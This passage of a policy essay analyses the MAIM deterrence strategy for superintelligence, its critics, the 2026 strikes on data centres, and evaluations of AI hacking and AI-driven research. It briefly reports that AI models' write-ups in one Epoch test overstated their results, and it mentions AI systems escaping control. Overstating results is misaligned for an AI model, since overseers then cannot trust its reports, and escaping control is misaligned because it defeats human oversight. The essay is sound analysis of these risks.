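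The 90 per cent figure may also be too high. Abecassis expected sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model and their hardware is spread over many sites. He noted that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. He acknowledged that the sample was small. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, went further, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think projects are more fragile, partly because powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

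If sabotage is unreliable, deterrence has to depend more on the extra penalties. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor suffer even if the action succeeds. Denial is usually less dangerous. Abecassis concluded that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. He acknowledged in MAIM's favour that governments are often cautious. A leader might abandon a project with a 90 per cent chance of failure even if its expected value were positive.

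The RAND objection also assumes that a state gets nothing in return for halting. If its rival accepted the same limits and inspections, and the state valued that at 15 in the illustration above, it would prefer to halt even without any extra penalty. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view of deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, and it means that mutual limits and inspections may matter more than the sabotage.

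Their direct reply was that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals would respond in steps, showing at each step that they were willing to go further. By tying their strongest threats to a recursion, they would encourage the racer to use safer methods. The racer would have to spend money on hardening its facilities instead of on research. If it kept hardening them and refusing to negotiate, other states would know what it intended and could justify stronger measures.

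This is a good case for using sabotage to slow a race, but it leaves much of the objection about deterrence unanswered. A state that has been slowed and exposed is still racing, and the stronger measures are the escalation the critics feared. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in practice no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response, but that is the point in dispute. Mazarr notes that a state that finishes before the attack comes could use its superintelligence to prevent the attack, so delay may even give the racer another reason to hurry.

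Delaney quantified these doubts. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a superintelligence held only by the United States to leave it almost powerless, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. If both happened, he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its authors predict. Leaving out the last step gives 42 per cent, which is a closer estimate for the more modest success that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, in which a racer is slowed but not stopped. These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

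### Would it cause war?

Wildeford and Delaney argued that the threat of Chinese sabotage might not keep the United States from pursuing superintelligence, because the United States could deter the sabotage. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that an American superintelligence was a smaller risk than a nuclear war. If they attacked anyway, neither side could be sure how far the conflict would escalate.

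The RAND authors worried that the standoff would be dangerous even before any attack. In a passage that Mazarr later quoted, they predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja answered this last charge by arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively, and that its rivals are defending themselves. They argued that governments could come to see such a project as an act of war, much as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They said that any race for superintelligence carries the dangers of misjudgement and panic, and that without some way to interfere with a rival's project, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia,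 might prefer outright war.

MAIM's threat has to be coercive to work, even if it is justified. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in TIME that the United States must make clear that a destabilizing rival project will provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, could not say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. But a government that followed the paper's advice would add to the fear by openly preparing attacks. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction by making a first strike the policy.

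The standoff could also become more dangerous as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect well-funded AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because AI systems can find and fix flaws in the projects' software. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder too. They warn that the standoff would be dangerously unstable if only missile threats still worked. A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training its most advanced model there. Barnett and Scher say sabotage might become less effective with repeated use, because the victim learns from each attack what to protect.

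This is the most serious of the objections about war, because hardening removes the milder options for escalation. The paper advises against hardening, but AI companies may do it anyway, since they have every reason to protect themselves against thieves and terrorists. Both states could then be left with only the most dangerous threats, even though neither had decided to break the standoff.

### The case for defying the threat

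Wildeford and Delaney describe the option that most directly challenges the paper, which is for the United States to refuse to be deterred. The country would harden its AI projects, keep rivals guessing about how advanced they were, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. They call this risky but say it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. This approach would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, including China's place in it, when the United States might otherwise have used AI to make the international order more liberal and democratic. MAIM also faces a political obstacle, since a president who slowed American AI because of Chinese threats could appear to be giving in to blackmail.

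In the illustration above, if hardening cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 50 per cent, the expected gain from racing would rise from 10 to 50. China would then have to threaten much heavier penalties, and imposing them would hurt China more because the United States would retaliate.

Each part of the plan has a weakness, though. Hardening takes years, so China would have a reason to attack before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to produce panic, and secrecy would make Arnold's false positives more likely. The promise of retaliation depends on knowing who attacked, but Wildeford and Delaney themselves object to MAIM on the grounds that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack. The promise is more believable against a missile strike, but it would still require an American president to risk nuclear war over a data centre.

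Delaney recommends that supporters of a race combine hardening and retaliation with efforts to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) offers some hope, suggesting that a rival might hold back from preventive war if it were merely more confident that it would not be crushed. But reassurance requires openness, which is hard to combine with concealment. Delaney also doubts that any earlier promise could bind Washington once it had a decisive advantage.

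A bunker can protect a project from missiles, but the plan does nothing about loss of control, which Wildeford and Delaney also fear. Defiance therefore appeals most to someone who is fairly confident that the United States could control the AI it built. Delaney suggests weighing that confidence against how bad a nuclear war would be and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States. For someone who thinks safe superintelligence is almost impossible without a long pause, even a dangerous standoff could be the better choice.

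Two of the RAND critics later still favored hardening but no longer favored a bid for victory. Mazarr proposed combining hardening with mutual promises not to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed making American AI resilient enough that a rival would have little to gain from attacking it.

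## Data centre strikes and rival strategies in 2026

Throughout 2025, the dispute over sabotage was about attacks that nobody had yet tried. In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and both sides struck data centres.

### The attacks

The first strikes hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. They hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, then a second site there and one in Bahrain on 2 March, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported Amazon's account that drones directly struck the two Emirati sites, while a strike in Bahrain landed near the site there. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and putting out the fires caused water damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described outages in banking,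 payments and delivery apps across the region.

On 11 March a strike hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that The Jerusalem Post described as largely responsible for paying Iran's armed forces. Geopolitical Monitor attributed the attack to the United States and Israel. An Iranian strike then damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). According to a timeline by Breached.company, this strike took place on 1 April at the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, which housed AWS equipment.

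A ceasefire broke down in July. On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim could not verify the claim at the time (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026), but Goldman later cited satellite images of extensive damage (*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026). On 24 July the Guards said they had destroyed the remaining building of an Amazon data centre. They did not give its location, according to 每经网 (*伊朗称袭击美国亚马逊公司一数据中心*, 2026), but РИА Новости placed it in Bahrain (*В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне*, 2026).

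Goldman dates the first attack on Amazon in Bahrain to 30 April, which is almost certainly a mistake. That is the date of an AWS status update about the damage in the Emirates, and the Bahrain site had been hit eight weeks earlier.

Goldman's total of at least five data centres is better supported. The three Amazon sites attacked in March and the bank in Tehran make four. The Batelco building is the fifth, unless it was the Bahrain site already damaged in March. The July missiles probably hit a site already counted. A reported strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai should not be counted, because the emirate's media office denied it.

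In mid-September Amazon still could not restore its damaged Bahrain facility or one of its Emirati availability zones (groups of data centres kept physically apart from the others), according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

### What the strikes say about sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued that nobody could protect a surface data centre from hypersonic missiles. Iran, a much weaker power than China, hit data centres with drones and cruise missiles, despite air defences that worked well. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones had landed by 6 May, and concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But a defence that stops about 95 per cent of incoming weapons is less reassuring for the owner of a single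 building worth billions than for a city.

Putting a data centre out of service does not necessarily stop the work done in it. AWS told its customers to move to other regions, and Chan found the disruption localized and limited. AI developers could move their work in the same way, as Abecassis had argued. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iran, whereas American data centres are an ocean away from China. What happened in Bahrain does not weaken Mazarr's objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of such targets without nuclear weapons.

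Iran was also not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The Fars news agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site in March to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. In July the Guards cited Amazon's services to American military intelligence and retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Iran also named Stargate UAE, a very large AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, as a target, but the sites on Goldman's list were ordinary cloud and banking facilities.

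The countries were also already at war. The hard decision under MAIM is whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime because of what its computers might soon produce, and no government faced that decision in 2026. The United States and China were not exchanging threats over AI projects, so the war provides very little evidence of whether such threats would deter either of them.

The strikes offer some evidence on whether fear of attack slows data centre construction. Soliman thinks Iran wanted to make investors nervous about the Gulf's AI plans and failed. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment firm Brookfield kept to a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar. But Soliman was writing before the July attacks. By August, Goldman was reporting that insurance costs were rising steeply and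 that some insurers were refusing to cover certain risks. Governments with a strategic reason to build seem to have carried on while private companies hesitated, which suggests that a superpower would be hard to deter.

### Cyberattacks by AI

Hendrycks and colleagues expected most sabotage to be done by hacking rather than with missiles. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its strongest evidence yet on how easy such hacking might be. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes tests of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Its designers had not planted any route in, so the models had to find their own.

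GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

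The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A leading AI laboratory would have staff, and probably AI systems, watching for intruders. Even after breaking into a network, a saboteur still has to do damage that the victim cannot quickly repair.

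Even so, the result makes cyber sabotage more likely to succeed, as the paper's argument requires. But MAIM depends on the state that is behind being able to sabotage the AI projects of the state that is ahead, and here the newest American models did what an older one could not. The leader will usually also have the best AI for finding its own weaknesses.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, is six to seven months behind the top closed models on cybersecurity. If that lag holds, Beijing, small states and criminal groups could all have access to something close to GPT-6.2 Astra's skill by the middle of 2027. More potential saboteurs would make any project less safe and make it harder for a victim to know whom to blame. Some of them would also not care about keeping a standoff stable.

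### How near recursion is

A rival has a reason to attack only if fully automated AI research looks close. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do one central part of that work, inventing a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find something as good. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

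GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, with 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even with prior knowledge of it. The test covered only one invention, and another might have produced a different score, but the result is direct evidence that a laboratory could not have dismissed its researchers in the autumn of 2026.

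A month later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a different method and got a more alarming result. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human team, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

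The two findings are compatible, because AI can double the speed of a laboratory in which people still supply many of the best ideas. A doubling is far less than the tenfold speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy*. With a doubling, a rival that started a year late would begin one year of ordinary progress behind, compared with nine years under a tenfold speedup. A one-year lead is worth worrying about but hardly amounts to a strategic monopoly. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a tenfold speedup could become relevant soon.

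METR's wide range also matters for Arnold's problem of seeing the danger in time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which suggests that METR saw material outsiders normally wouldn't. METR still could not say whether the company's progress had sped up by a third or tripled. A foreign intelligence service would have much worse information when deciding whether to attack.

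### Two strategies built on resilience

RAND researchers objected to MAIM in March 2025, and members of that group published two alternatives in 2026. Mazarr calls his "Resilient Equilibrium". It starts from a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its advantages take years to turn into products or weapons. No single moment would then let one country dominate the rest. The greater danger would be a growing series of separate threats, such as engineered pathogens, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape control.

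Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI development, and to show restraint in using new capabilities. He concedes that such promises would not be enough alone, because the two countries trust each other too little. He would therefore also have the United States invest heavily in intelligence on foreign AI programmes and make sure it never falls decisively behind. His strategy relies mostly on resilience, which covers dispersing, concealing and defending data centres and preparing the rest of society for attacks and breakdowns.

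In "AGI Rideout", Frelinger and Mueller propose a less ambitious strategy that tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. The US government would make the American AI industry hard to disrupt, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, and keep its options open however the technology develops. The name recalls the idea in nuclear strategy that a country whose forces can ride out a first strike does not have to launch them on a doubtful warning.

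Both plans call for the hardening that MAIM would limit. The disagreement comes from two readings of the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat data centres like the cities that the superpowers agreed to leave exposed to missiles. Mazarr treats them more like missile submarines, which both sides carefully protected so that they could retaliate after an attack. An attacker that cannot destroy them gains little by striking first.

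Which comparison fits depends on what the data centre is used for. Protecting a data centre from attack makes everyone safer if it supports the economy and the armed forces, because rivals are less tempted to bomb it, but not if it is months from producing a superweapon, because a bunker would give its owner time to finish. Mazarr's plan is therefore better if progress stays gradual, and he accepts that a single sharp threshold could change how leaders think. The forecasts for 2027 cast doubt on the assumption of gradual progress. His aim of never falling behind could also keep the race going, since each country may insist on a small lead to be safe.

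Hardening also has practical limits. A property insurer told Goldman that little can protect a data centre against bombs and drones, so operators rely on other centres to take over. Soliman likewise recommends spreading capacity over several sites, with spare power and cooling, alongside air defence. Dispersal seems the more promising part of Mazarr's plan, though it is hard to reconcile with the wish to train the largest models in one place.

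An earlier RAND model helps explain what resilience could achieve. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and at a faster, riskier one. The winner receives a payoff, and the loser receives a smaller one from using the winner's AGI. The model assumes that exactly one country will get AGI and that neither can attack the other's project, so it leaves out the standoff MAIM is meant to produce.

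A country's incentive to race depends partly on how much more it values winning than coming second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going faster raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, and that it counts the added danger as a loss of 10. If winning is worth 100 and second place 20, speed brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the country races. If it could make second place worth 70, the gain would fall to 0.3 × 30 = 9, and it would keep to the normal pace. Bunkers for data centres would do little to make losing more bearable, but Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces might do more.

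### What governments and the authors did

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the nearest thing to an American AI Manhattan Project, at least in name. Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data and use AI for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. It does not set out to build AGI, merge the leading laboratories or secure a monopoly, so it is not the programme that Hendrycks and colleagues opposed. By their reasoning, Beijing would have more cause to worry about the private companies trying to automate AI research.

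Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly endorsed a threat to sabotage the other's AI projects. In early 2026, Mazarr found little sign that either was thinking in those terms. American officials assumed that they could keep their lead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking described a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Each government may have secret plans for sabotage, but these would not deter a rival that did not know about them.

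The three authors went in different directions. In June 2025 Wang left Scale AI to lead a new Meta laboratory whose stated goal is superintelligence, only three months after warning what such projects could provoke. This did not plainly contradict the paper, which had not asked companies to stop developing advanced AI. In a *New York Times* essay that August, Schmidt and Selina Xu criticized Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI and urged more attention to using existing AI. Hendrycks continued to defend deterrence, most fully in the September reply with Khoja.

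### Pacing by agreement

By the summer of 2026 a different approach to automated AI research had gained support inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept on-site evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

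This targets the same activity as Hendrycks's red line, but relies on inspectors and domestic law instead of saboteurs. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see things that spies and satellites cannot, and a government could reassure a rival by sharing some of their findings, without first being threatened.

But an American law would not bind China. If the American lead is about six months, one 90-day wait would use up half of it and a second would use up the rest, unless Chinese developers also wait or a shortage of chips holds them back. The United States could therefore delay alone once, or perhaps twice, without falling behind. The plan also faces opposition at home. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Pacing development over several generations of models would need Beijing's cooperation, and Hendrycks,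 Schmidt and Wang doubt that any such agreement would last without the threat of force behind it.
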